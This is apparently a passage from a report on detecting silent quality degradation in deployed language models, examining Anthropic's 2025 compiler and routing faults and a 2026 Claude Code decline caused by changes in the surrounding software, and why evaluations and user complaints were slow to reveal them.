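| A compiler fault sometimes dropped the likeliest token | August 25–26 | Confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5 | September 4 |

The first fault began 30 days before its fix. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only when the complaints became more frequent and persistent late in the month. User reports also led Anthropic to reverse the change behind the compiler fault for another model, Claude Opus 3, on September 12. That day, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put fixes in place.

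Anthropic's evaluations did not show the degradation that users were reporting. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still pass a test. The evaluations were noisy, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

The first fault would have been hard to see in any overall average because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose accuracy on misrouted requests fell from 90% to 60%. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy would fall by 0.24 percentage points, while a random sample of 1,000 labelled requests has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. With 16% affected, overall accuracy would fall by 4.8 points. But averages understated the harm to some users, because follow-up requests tended to go to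 the same wrong server. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one misrouted message.

It is unknown whether a label-free signal would have revealed the degradation sooner. The compiler fault reduced stability because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, but the postmortem includes no measurements of how consistent repeated answers were. The stray characters were visible in the outputs, but Anthropic added tests for them to its deployment process only after the fault, so there is no detection rate.

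The 2026 study of near-tied prompts cites the incident as a reason for monitoring but did not test its method on it, and the log-probability study did not include Anthropic among its ten providers. A small test could also miss the faulty servers. When the first fault affected 0.8% of requests, five prompts sent three times each would have had an 11% chance of reaching a server with that fault, assuming each request was routed independently. The sticky routing makes this figure uncertain, and reaching a faulty server would not guarantee an alarm.

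By the time of the postmortem, Anthropic had developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions. It said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it asked users to keep reporting problems. These reports serve as incomplete labels, since programmers often discover that code is wrong by running it.

### A decline outside the model

Faults in the software around the model caused a later decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints to changes in three things: the default amount of reasoning, the storage of earlier reasoning, and instructions meant to shorten answers. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, which developers use to call the models directly. Anthropic had resolved all three problems by April 20.

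Willison (2026) quotes the report's account of the storage fault. On March 26, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. A test that sends single, unrelated prompts could not reproduce this fault because it appeared only when someone resumed an idle session.

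Complaints again drew attention to the problem but were hard to interpret. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. Comparing the API's output distribution with its earlier output would not have revealed the problem, because the API had not changed. To detect such faults, a monitor has to test the product that people use, including long sessions and breaks between messages.
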